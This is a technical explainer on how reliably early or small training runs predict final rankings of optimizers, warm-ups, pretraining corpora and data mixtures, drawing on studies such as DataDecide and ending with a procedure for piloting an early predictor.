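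Rankings can change with training length even when every run completes its own schedule. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the optimizer Muon performed best on models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters trained on 20 to 80 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. At 160 tokens per parameter, the optimizers Soap and Kron performed better than Muon. A shortened run that completes its schedule avoids the error caused by an unfinished one, but its ranking may still apply only to short training.

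### Warm-up

Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. If the warm-up is linear and lasts five epochs, the rate averages a tenth of its peak during the first epoch and reaches a fifth by the end. Ranking runs by first-epoch score then compares a run whose weights have barely changed with runs that started at their peak learning rate.

Rankings can still reverse after the learning-rate warm-up ends. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models with 60 to 350 million parameters and held the learning rate constant after the warm-up. At high peak rates, a longer warm-up could give a worse loss at first and a better one later. In one example, the order reversed after both warm-ups had ended. The best 128,000-step runs used 30,000 to 50,000 steps for warm-up.

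Topollai and Choromanska reproduced this reversal in a simple model without any noise. If h is the steepness of the loss in some direction (its curvature), one step multiplies the loss in that direction by

(1 − ηh)²

Suppose the learning rate η times the curvature h in a steep direction is 1.95 at the peak rate. Each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side, so the loss in that direction falls by only about 10% per step. Halfway through the warm-up, ηh is 0.975, and a single step removes more than 99.9% of that loss. A longer warm-up takes more steps at rates that remove this error quickly, but makes slower progress in the flat directions.

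Wu and colleagues found no short-horizon bias without noise, which seems to contradict this. But their greedy schedule could choose a new learning rate and momentum at every step. Topollai and Choromanska compared schedules that had to rise linearly and then stay constant, so a schedule that does worse early can still do better later.

A cooldown is unlikely to correct the ranking in this case, because adding a decay phase mostly left the order of the warm-ups unchanged. Extrapolation worked better. Topollai and Choromanska used the first 32,000 steps to fit a formula for the loss, with terms for the drawbacks and benefits of warm-up. They then used the formula to choose a warm-up for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen warm-ups had losses about 0.002 above the best available, compared with 0.014 for a standard warm-up of 1,000 steps. But 32,000 steps is a quarter of the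 longest run, so this result doesn't show that the formula would work after 1% of training.

### Regularization and model size

Regularization is any method that helps keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout, for example, makes the training task harder from the first step. Like strong augmentation, strong dropout will probably make a network learn more slowly at first and overfit less later.

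Weight decay acts more gradually. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a common decay setting of 0.0005, each step shrinks every weight by 0.005%. This adds up to about 0.5% over an epoch of 98 steps, and would reach about 62% over 200 epochs at a constant learning rate if gradient updates did not counteract it. A first-epoch score therefore gives little direct information about how much weight decay is best.

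Wen and colleagues found in experiments that changing a single hyperparameter, such as weight decay, could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off, which made the early comparison misleading. Stronger weight decay usually slows the initial drop in loss, though this is an inference from how weight decay works.

Large networks can also be at a disadvantage early in training, partly because of their settings. Topollai and Choromanska found that larger models needed a longer warm-up to train successfully. A large model may fail with a small model's warm-up, but a suitable warm-up keeps it at low learning rates for longer. This account also fits Guan and colleagues' larger image networks, which started erratically but reached a lower final loss. These results don't imply that a large network with suitable settings must start slowly.

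### Candidates that start well and end badly

Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) gave each CIFAR-10 training image a 30% chance of a wrong label. They trained three fully connected networks and measured the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled images. The largest network learned only the correctly labelled images for about 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. The very low learning rate of 0.00001 probably made both phases unusually long.

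An early score is measured before wrong labels do much harm, so it tends to favour candidates that fit the data quickly, including those that will later memorize the errors. It may also make a noisy dataset look nearly as good as a clean one.

Wrong labels in the validation set are less of a problem for ranking, provided that they are random. Suppose 30% of validation labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. A network with a true accuracy of a then has an expected measured accuracy of

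0.7a + 0.3(1 − a)/9

Networks with true accuracies of 91% and 88% would score 64% and 62%. Their order would stay the same, but noise could more easily hide the smaller gap. Systematic errors, such as labelling most wolves as dogs, could change the order.

Small datasets can cause a similar late decline even when every label is correct, because the network starts to memorize examples once they repeat. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, describe the later risk with a quantity called effective model complexity. This is the largest number of training examples, n, that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

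EMC = max{n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε}

where ε is a small error rate, for which they used 0.1. The definition covers the whole procedure, so training for longer raises the complexity of the same network. If a network can fit 5,000 images after 2,000 steps and 50,000 images after 20,000 steps, it reaches the limit of a 5,000-image dataset ten times sooner.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect test error to behave unusually when this complexity is close to the size of the dataset. In their experiments with wrong labels, test error fell and then rose for medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data. Early scores can't show which candidates will follow this pattern, because they are measured while test error is still falling.

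Instability is a third reason for a late decline. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training a large language model, places most of the instability in the first 30% of training. One epoch out of 100 would cover only a small part of that period. A warm-up can also delay instability, since a peak learning rate that is too high does no damage until the run approaches it. If the warm-up lasts longer than the first epoch, the early score is no evidence that the peak rate is safe. Naik and colleagues' predictor missed some runs that collapsed later.

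The K2-V2 developers watched for spikes in the training loss. The loss often recovered on its own after narrow spikes, so the developers returned to an earlier checkpoint only after wide ones, which indicate that training is starting to diverge.

### Epoch-wise double descent

Sometimes test error falls, rises and then falls again during a single run. Nakkiran and colleagues named this epoch-wise double descent. (A related effect, model-wise double descent, appears when researchers compare fully trained networks of increasing size.)

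Their main example was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels randomly changed to wrong ones. They trained it for up to 4,000 epochs with Adam, a constant learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 128 images, and random crops and flips. Test error peaked around when the network could first fit nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, then fell again with further training. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final test error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping at the first rise would have given a worse network.

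Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network that can only just fit the data must distort its general rule to fit the wrong labels, while one with spare capacity can memorize them and still perform well on new examples. Kubo and colleagues found some support for this. As their networks learned the wrong labels, the later layers increasingly separated the signals for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. But this separation was not enough to produce double descent, because their medium-sized network separated the two about as well as the largest and did not show it.

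The shape of the test error curve also depends on network size. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, test error kept falling for small networks, followed a U-shape for medium ones and showed double descent for large ones. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) similarly found that, on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, only convolutional networks above a certain width showed double descent within 4,000 epochs.

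Double descent is a minor concern for a first-epoch score because the first epoch comes well before the peak in test error. It is a greater risk for methods such as successive halving, which compare runs several times. If a comparison falls near a run's peak, the method may discard that run even though it would have recovered.

### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in small transformers trained on arithmetic tables (*Grokking*, 2022). Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, trained on half of the table, and had to predict the other half.

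The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, without weight decay. The full table has 9,312 entries, so with batches of 512, an epoch on half of them takes about nine steps. The approximate timings were:

| Event | Steps | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy is almost perfect | Under 1,000 | About 100 |
| Validation accuracy begins to rise clearly | 100,000 | About 11,000 |
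| Validation accuracy is almost perfect | 1,000,000 | About 110,000 |

For the first 10% of this run, validation accuracy gave almost no indication that the network would ever solve the task. A search based on early validation scores could not have distinguished this network from one that would never solve it.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In another task, the network learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. When it trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%. With much more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most of the other changes tested.

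### How common these effects are in ordinary training

Epoch-wise double descent seems to require label noise in most settings researchers have tested. In the summary of their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues list double descent for networks trained with 10% to 20% wrong labels, but for none trained without added noise. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) removed the wrong labels from one such experiment, and the double descent disappeared. Of the three networks that Kubo and colleagues trained with 30% wrong labels, only the largest showed double descent.

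Real datasets contain wrong labels, so the effect could occur in practice. But these experiments used high levels of label noise and trained for thousands of epochs. Someone training on a reasonably clean dataset for 100 or 200 epochs is much more likely to see ordinary overfitting.

Researchers have produced grokking outside arithmetic, though mostly with unusual settings. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules. Chou and colleagues re-examined the image example, MNIST. Grokking there required initial weights more than four times their normal size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. With standard weights and all the data, test accuracy rose without the delay.

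In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that there is little evidence of grokking in real applications. They note that the effect weakens as datasets grow and that earlier attempts to find it in realistic settings failed. Chou and colleagues also write that the extreme forms of grokking and double descent typically do not arise in real-world training.

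Studies of language models have found milder delays. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. After the loss on some groups of training texts had levelled off, accuracy on related test questions rose sharply, with longer delays for harder material. They found no moment at which the whole model grokked.

Those rises are sharp partly because of the method. The researchers kept questions that the model answered correctly at every checkpoint from some point on, and grouped them by when that point came, so accuracy within each group had to jump at about that time. The delays are better evidence, although they depend on how well the researchers matched questions to training texts.

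*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar delay on five grammar tests in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. The researchers grouped the test items by exposure in the training text, and accuracy rose first on the exposed items.

Grokking is therefore a weak reason to distrust an early score in ordinary image training. For language models, the practical risk is measuring a skill before it has appeared. Candidates that all score near chance on a test early in training may differ greatly later, and their early order on that test is mostly noise.

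### Warning signs and remedies

Early scores are safer for deciding which runs to continue than for choosing a winner. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of tuning language models on human preferences, uses early scores to allocate further training instead of fixing one stopping point for every run, because rankings sometimes fluctuated even after they had become informative.

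In the table below, "too low" means that a candidate ranks lower early in training than at the end. E marks entries based on experiments or recorded training runs, and R marks entries based on reasoning.

| Cause | Error in the early rank | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate, lowered later | Too low (E) | Loss drops sharply when the rate falls (E) | After several epochs, lower the rate on a copy before scoring (E) |
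| Long warm-up | Too low (E) | Rate is still rising or has only just peaked (R) | Fit a formula to the losses so far and extrapolate (E) |
| Strong dropout or weight decay | Too low, or little difference (R) | High training loss, but validation loss close to it (R) | Fully train a finalist at each strength (R) |
| Large network | Sometimes too low (E) | Erratic loss in the first few epochs (E) | Adjust the warm-up to the size (E) and keep a large finalist (R) |
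| Wrong training labels | Too high (R) | Test loss rises while training loss falls (E) | Check a sample of labels and extend the trial (R) |
| Small dataset | Too high (R) | Validation loss rises while training loss falls (R) | Compare candidates after repeated passes through the data (R) |
| Late instability | Too high (E) | Wide spikes in training loss (E) | Return to an earlier checkpoint (E) and lower the peak rate (R) |
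| Epoch-wise double descent | Too low near the peak (E) | Test error rises as the network begins to fit wrong labels (E) | Correct the labels (E) or continue one affected run as a check (R) |
| Grokking | Uninformative, with scores near chance (E) | Perfect training accuracy with validation accuracy near chance (E) | Add data or weight decay (E) |

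## Choosing pretraining data for language models from small or unfinished runs

A large language model gets most of its training during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, or corpus. The model usually sees most of this text only once, so a score taken after one epoch is the final score. An early score has to come from the same model after it has trained on a fraction of its planned tokens, or from a smaller model trained on fewer tokens.

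Late memorization is less of a risk when training repeats few examples, but learning curves can still cross, and a small model may benefit from different data than a large one. Developers rarely find out whether they chose the right corpus, because they would have to train the large model on every candidate.

### DataDecide

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made this check in *DataDecide* with models small enough to train many times. They trained 1,050 models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. Some of the corpora were well-known collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb. Others were variants that left out one source (such as computer code), mixed two collections, or applied a stricter quality filter. Every model was due to train on about 100 tokens per parameter, which is 15 billion tokens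 for a model with 150 million parameters and 100 billion tokens for one with 1 billion. Batch size and learning rate depended on model size but not on the corpus.

The researchers scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge and common sense. For the true ranking, they ordered the corpora by the average accuracy of the three 1-billion-parameter models trained on each. They needed several seeds because, for some corpora, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was up to 2 points on most benchmarks.

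Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the right order, a Kendall coefficient of 0.6. One such run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 corpora takes about half the compute of one full run. Pairwise accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. However, *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) points out that high pairwise accuracy does not by itself limit how much worse a wrongly chosen corpus can be.

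### Unfinished runs and scaling laws

Unfinished runs predicted the final ranking as well as finished runs that used the same compute. For example, finishing a 150-million-parameter run takes as much compute as training a 300-million-parameter model on 24% of its tokens. A developer can therefore use either, though they can also continue the unfinished run.

This seems to conflict with Dong and Yang's image benchmark, where short runs with a complete learning-rate schedule ranked designs better than long runs cut off early. Their short and long runs used the same networks, but in DataDecide a finished run with the same compute as an unfinished one has a smaller model, which may cancel out any benefit from completing the schedule. DataDecide's candidates also differed only in their data, whereas many of the reversals in the previous section came from differences in learning rate, warm-up or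 optimizer.

Ranking corpora at a single size assumes that their order stays the same as models grow. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to results at several sizes, could in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another. For each corpus, Magnusson and colleagues fitted two formulas in sequence:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first equation predicts the loss L on a benchmark from the training compute C, and the second converts that loss into accuracy using an S-shaped curve. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers tried eight versions of this method, and none ranked the corpora better than single-size runs with the same total compute.

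Five of the eight versions missed the accuracy of the largest models by 2.6 to 3.2 points on average. Two that predicted accuracy directly from the size of the run missed by 17 and 42 points. The worst version had separate terms for parameters and tokens, and missed by 65 points on average. It probably failed because every model had about the same number of tokens per parameter, which makes the two effects almost impossible to separate. The observed trends crossed frequently, but the researchers could not easily distinguish real crossings from noise.

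Using more of each run's history doesn't fully solve the problem. *Meta Models* (2026) forecast DataDecide results from checkpoints (saved copies of a model) taken throughout training, but its predictions for 1-billion-parameter models were still 2.44 points too low on average. If the error were the same for every corpus, it wouldn't change the ranking, but it would still matter to someone who needs to know what accuracy to expect. Forecasting accuracy seems to require runs fairly close to the target in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve problems, and the forecasts became reliable once the largest run used for fitting had about 0.3% to 1% of the target's compute.

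### Why some benchmarks are predictable early

The 80% figure is for the average of ten benchmarks, which differed widely in how easy they were to predict. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, tiny models could predict the ranking with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, gave no useful ranking until compute passed a threshold. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves did better than trivial predictions.

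A benchmark can rank corpora only if the differences between them are larger than the noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured both for a range of benchmarks:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over a run's last checkpoints / average score

Suppose that models trained on different corpora score between 30% and 36% on a benchmark, and that a single model's score varies by 0.5 points between checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 6 / 0.5 = 12. If the models scored between 30% and 31.5%, the ratio would be 3. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with pairwise accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted pairwise accuracy well.

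Measuring noise between checkpoints needs no extra training runs. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this noise is a fair substitute for noise between seeds by training 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

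Averaging several checkpoints reduces this noise. When 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters, checkpoint averaging raised pairwise accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the mean score across 30 benchmarks. On most individual benchmarks, the gain was less than one point. A moving average also improved comparisons between unfinished runs at almost every point in training.

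### Accuracy and the probability of the correct answer

Accuracy discards much of the information in a small model's output. For multiple-choice questions, the model assigns a probability to the text of each answer, and the two measures are:

accuracy = share of questions on which the correct answer has the highest probability

correct probability = average probability of the correct answer

The following made-up example compares models trained on two corpora. The probabilities are low because each model could continue the question in many other ways.

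| Question | Corpus A: correct answer | Corpus A: best wrong answer | Corpus B: correct answer | Corpus B: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Both models get only the first question right, so their accuracy is the same. The average correct probability is 0.03 for corpus A and 0.05 for corpus B. The model trained on corpus B is closer to getting the other two questions right, and a larger model trained on the same corpus might answer them correctly. In practice, Magnusson and colleagues also adjusted each probability for the length of the answer.

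With this kind of measure, small models could predict more than 80% of pairwise accuracy rankings on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks. This took 0.01% of the compute used to train the target model, about as much as finishing a 10-million-parameter run. On the coding benchmarks, accuracy had been almost useless as a predictor because small models solved hardly any problems.

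Correct probability loses its advantage as the small runs approach the size of the target. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, accuracy tended to become the better predictor. One likely reason is that correct probability doesn't measure how probable the wrong answers are. A corpus full of scientific text may make every scientific-sounding answer more probable, including the wrong ones. Familiarity with such text seems to be a useful sign in a weak model, but a stronger model also has to distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones.

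Heineman and colleagues used a related measure, bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

A 20-byte answer with a probability of one in a million scores about 1, and lower is better. The table shows how many pairs of corpora the 150-million-parameter models ordered correctly for the 1-billion-parameter models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Using the benchmark's usual score | Using bits per byte |
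|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0 | 90.0 |

Magnusson and colleagues define pairwise accuracy using the same measure for small and large models, so the two columns have different targets. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that small models can be used to predict which corpus will make correct solutions more probable, but not necessarily which will lead to more solved problems. On two mathematics benchmarks, they found that correct probability in small models did not predict the accuracy of large ones. Pairwise accuracy rose above 80% only when they scored the large models by correct probability too.

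Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended the idea from final answers to whole solutions. They gave a model a solution written by an expert and recorded statistics at each token, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's token. They averaged these statistics, sometimes giving more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model was uncertain. With models of 4 to 90 million parameters, their best measure ranked the DataDecide corpora as well as ordinary benchmark scores did, using about 10,000 times less compute. They had 80 basic measures to choose from, so part of that advantage could come from picking the best of many. For unfinished runs, the measures roughly halved the error when forecasting accuracy at 18 times the compute.

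### How training settings can reverse a ranking

DataDecide's fixed settings may favour corpora that happen to suit them. The alternative proposed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, judging each corpus at its own best settings, matches what developers do once they have chosen a corpus. In symbols:

best corpus = argmin over D of [ min over λ of loss(D, λ) ]

where D is a corpus and λ is a set of training settings.

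One experiment compared the web corpus DCLM with a version from which the researchers had removed more documents with repeated text. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each corpus at two similar learning rates, both typical in practice. DCLM gave better validation loss and average benchmark accuracy at the lower rate, but the more filtered version did better on both measures at the higher rate.

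Another experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six mixtures of text that an automatic filter had rated as better or worse. At a learning rate of 0.003, a mixture with 70% better-rated text seemed best. When each mixture was trained at its own best learning rate, an even split had a validation loss more than 0.05 lower than the 70% mixture. The gap between the best and worst of the six mixtures was just over 0.2, so choosing the 70% mixture would have been a substantial mistake.

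The main study covered 23 corpora, models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and more than 20,000 training runs. For each corpus, the researchers tuned the large models over a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight-decay values, a step most small-model studies avoid because it takes so much compute. They then checked how well small models with fixed settings predicted the resulting ranking of the corpora.

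At standard learning rates, the Spearman coefficient was below 0.75 for all three kinds of small model, but it rose above 0.92 when the rate was low enough. The researchers recommend a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically 0.00001 to 0.000001 for language models. Choosing only the few corpora that ranked highest at a standard rate could raise the large model's final validation loss by more than 0.25, while very low rates kept the increase from a wrong choice small.

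The two studies' results roughly agree for ordinary small runs, despite their different methods. If scores are roughly normal, a pairwise accuracy of 80% corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.8, which is close to the second study's result at standard learning rates. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different corpora and targets. DataDecide's results also cannot show how much its true ranking would change if each corpus had its own settings.

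### Why a very low learning rate may help

The researchers explain the reversals by looking at one training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in validation loss is approximately

Δloss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

where a measures how closely the training gradient agrees with the validation gradient, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss counteracts the step. Suppose corpus A has a = 1 and b = 8, and corpus B has a = 0.8 and b = 2.

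| Learning rate | Change with corpus A | Change with corpus B | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0079 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.060 | −0.070 | B |

The first term determines the ranking at a low learning rate, but the second term can reverse it at a higher one. The researchers found that rankings of corpora by the first term were similar in small and large models, with a correlation above 0.98 at low learning rates. This helps explain why rankings at low rates are consistent across model sizes.

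But the one-step argument doesn't explain why these rankings should match the results of tuned training. In the example, the best single step reduces the loss by 0.0625 with corpus A (at a rate of 0.125) and by 0.16 with corpus B (at 0.4). Ranking the corpora at the low rate therefore puts A first, although B is better for this step when the rate is tuned. Support for using low rates has to come from the experiments and a separate theorem.

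The theorem applies to a simplified network in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. If two corpora have different best achievable validation losses, a low learning rate will on average rank them correctly, provided the network is wide enough and training lasts long enough. The rate must lie between c/T and a fixed upper limit, where T is the number of steps and c is a constant. The upper limit keeps random variation from hiding the difference between the corpora, and the lower limit ensures that the network comes close to its best solution.

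The lower limit makes the theorem hard to apply to language models. The researchers acknowledge that their recommended rates are too slow to train a model fully, so their small models stop far from their best loss, but the theorem concerns networks that have almost finished learning. The theorem also assumes squared error and noise-free labels, so it offers only limited support for the method.

For real networks, the researchers derived a rough upper limit from the one-step formula:

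η ≤ Δa / (h(G² + σ²/B))

Here Δa is the smallest difference in a between any two corpora, h is the largest curvature, G is the largest gradient, σ² is the gradient noise and B is the batch size. The more similar two corpora are, the lower the rate must be to rank them. The rate also has a practical minimum, because in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic a change of less than about 0.0000001 to a weight of size 1 is lost to rounding.

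Low learning rates also worked in unfinished runs. For a 70-million-parameter model with a full run of 11,000 steps, the ranking after 3,000 steps had a correlation above 0.95 with the tuned ranking. Rankings after 1,000 steps were worse because the model was still halfway through its learning-rate warm-up. Shortening the warm-up from 2,000 steps to 200 made the ranking at 1,000 steps about as good as later ones.

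The method may also be biased, because with so little learning the ranking depends mainly on how closely a corpus resembles the validation text. Most of the loss results used validation text from the Pile, a large mixed collection, and ten of the 23 corpora were variants of the Pile. A corpus could therefore rank well because it resembles the Pile, even if it is no better for other purposes. But low learning rates also improved rankings on most of the five benchmarks, which suggests that resemblance to the Pile isn't the whole explanation. The largest target model had only 1 billion parameters, and every run used each text once.

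### When good text has to repeat

Some of the most useful text is scarce, so a long run repeats it while using most web text only once. A short run repeats the scarce text fewer times, so the data mixture that works best in a short run may be the wrong one for the long run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) studied this with 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles and a much larger collection of web text. Their full runs used about 3.7 billion tokens.

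For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best mixture in a full run was 15% Wikipedia and 85% web text, which repeats the Wikipedia articles about five times. In a run one sixteenth as long, the best choice was Wikipedia alone. The short run used each article only about twice, so it didn't show that heavier repetition would become harmful.

The solution was to shrink the Wikipedia collection by the same factor as the run. If both are one sixteenth of their full size, each remaining article repeats as often as it would in the full run. This reduced the error in the proportion of web text from 85 percentage points to 10. In a similar test with medical abstracts, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

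The method failed for a 30-million-parameter model, which did best with about 24 repetitions in the full run. Cutting the Wikipedia collection to a sixteenth left that model too little varied text to learn from. One short experiment was not enough with three sources of text, but experiments at two lengths found the best mixture for a 757-million-parameter model.

Zhou and colleagues' shortest experiment uses about 6% of the full run's tokens for each mixture, so testing ten mixtures would take about 60%. Most of their results come from single runs. They measured only the loss on Wikipedia and medical text, so a different mixture could be best for benchmark accuracy.

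### Mixtures and model size

The popular method RegMix assumes that data mixtures rank in roughly the same order as models grow, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) supports this in part. It fitted formulas to results from 512 mixtures tested on 1-million-parameter models, then compared the predicted order with results at 60 million and 1 billion parameters. A simple formula that added up the effect of each source recovered most of the order, though the test at 1 billion had only 64 mixtures.

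Other work has found that the best mixture changes with model size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models did best with more factual text and less mathematics and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used small runs to predict the best mixture for a 700-million-parameter model, and the predicted mixture did better than the one that was best at 200 million parameters.

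These findings are compatible because a set of hundreds of mixtures includes many poor ones, and results from small models can place those near the bottom even if the best mixture changes slightly. As with failed runs, ranking the poor mixtures correctly raises the correlation without showing that small models can be used to find the best one.

In the largest of these tests, *MergeMix* (2026) used a model with 8 billion parameters to find a data mixture for a late stage of pretraining. The same mixture then beat a hand-tuned one on a model with 16 billion parameters. However, the second model was only twice as large, and the researchers did not repeat the search on it, so they could not tell whether another mixture would have done better.

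### Predictions before and during fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on instructions or a specialist task, so even a score from the end of pretraining is an early measure of the finished model. *No Second Run* (2026) found that scores before fine-tuning did not fully capture how much different checkpoints could improve. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that had seen some specialist text during pretraining performed about the same after specialist training as models that had not. The benefit appeared only after further training on other data, when the models that had seen specialist text early often retained their specialist ability better.

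In that last stage, the methods were ranked by how well they balanced learning new material with retaining old. Their order appeared after 6% of the stage and lasted until the end. An early score can therefore be accurate for the current stage and still miss an effect on the next one.

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted fine-tuning results before full training began. They used more than 1,300 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested the predictor on 370 of them. It beat extrapolation from the start of a run. Its root mean squared error was 1.47 points, and 95.1% of forecasts were within 3 points of the true score. That is accurate enough to reject many poor runs, but probably not to rank runs with similar scores.

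Choices of fine-tuning data carried over fairly well between model sizes. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) chose mixtures of instruction data with a 32-billion-parameter model, then tested them on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The chosen mixture beat an even mixture in 11 of 12 tests, by 4.44 points on average. However, a developer trying to save compute would do the reverse, choosing data with a small model to train a larger one. The method's map of which data helps which task did not carry over to a second corpus, although that comparison changed other conditions too.

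Approximate choices may transfer better from small models to large ones than exact choices do. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied how to divide an annotation budget between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The best division changed inconsistently with model size, but the range of nearly best divisions was much more stable.

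Validation loss can also be a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for models fine-tuned on mathematics, selecting checkpoints by checking their generated answers worked better than selecting them by validation loss with the same amount of validation data. It remained unclear whether either method was better than keeping the last checkpoint.

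In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to choose among listed answers, training each for one epoch on about 13 million Chinese questions. After 20% of the epoch, the 2-billion-parameter model already led the smallest in all four subject areas, as it did at the end. But at 60%, its accuracy on general questions had dropped from 72.56% to 71.87%, even though validation loss had fallen at every checkpoint they evaluated. That accuracy later recovered and finished at about 74%.

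One group of 3,151 questions about product catalogues accounts for the drop. Accuracy on it fell from 75.06% to 30.05%, which lowered the score on all 96,922 general questions by about 1.5 points. Accuracy on the remaining general questions must therefore have risen by almost a point. The validation set had only 1,200 questions across all subjects. If ten of them were about product catalogues, a similar collapse would have raised the average loss by only about 0.03, which improvements elsewhere could easily offset.

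Each model was trained only once, so the timing of the drop could be due to chance. But accuracy on the catalogue questions was also unstable in the 4-billion-parameter run, at 77.85%, 62.36%, 73.31%, 70.01% and 64.58% over five successive checkpoints. Someone who needed the model for product catalogues would have had to test those questions separately, at more than one checkpoint.

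## Testing an early predictor before relying on it

In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, one-epoch scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with later accuracy in one setting and about zero in two others. The scores alone did not show whether they were predictive, so a researcher has to run a pilot, training a sample of candidates to the end and comparing their results with their early scores.

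A team might want to screen 200 configurations of an image network by their scores after one epoch, when a full run takes 100 epochs. Testing that score in a pilot with 56 full runs would take 5,600 epochs. For a single search, the team would do better to skip the pilot and train 56 finalists. A pilot makes sense when the team will use the same score in many searches. If the pilot lets the team promote eight finalists per search instead of 20, each search saves 1,200 epochs, and after five searches the team has saved more epochs than the pilot took.

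### Running the pilot

1. Write down the decision: the candidates, the early score, the final result and the largest acceptable loss.
2. Score every candidate, sort the candidates into bands by score, and draw a random sample from each band.
3. Train the sampled candidates from scratch to the end, with new random seeds.
4. Measure agreement across the whole pilot, then without the failed runs, then among the candidates with the highest early scores.
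5. Calculate the regret from taking the early leader and from keeping the best few.
6. Choose how many candidates to promote in real searches.

Writing the decision down first makes a bad result harder to explain away. For the audits in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Michele Viola wrote down each prediction and the value that would decide it before reading any scores. Of the 20 predictions that did not follow closely from the paper's theory, six failed.

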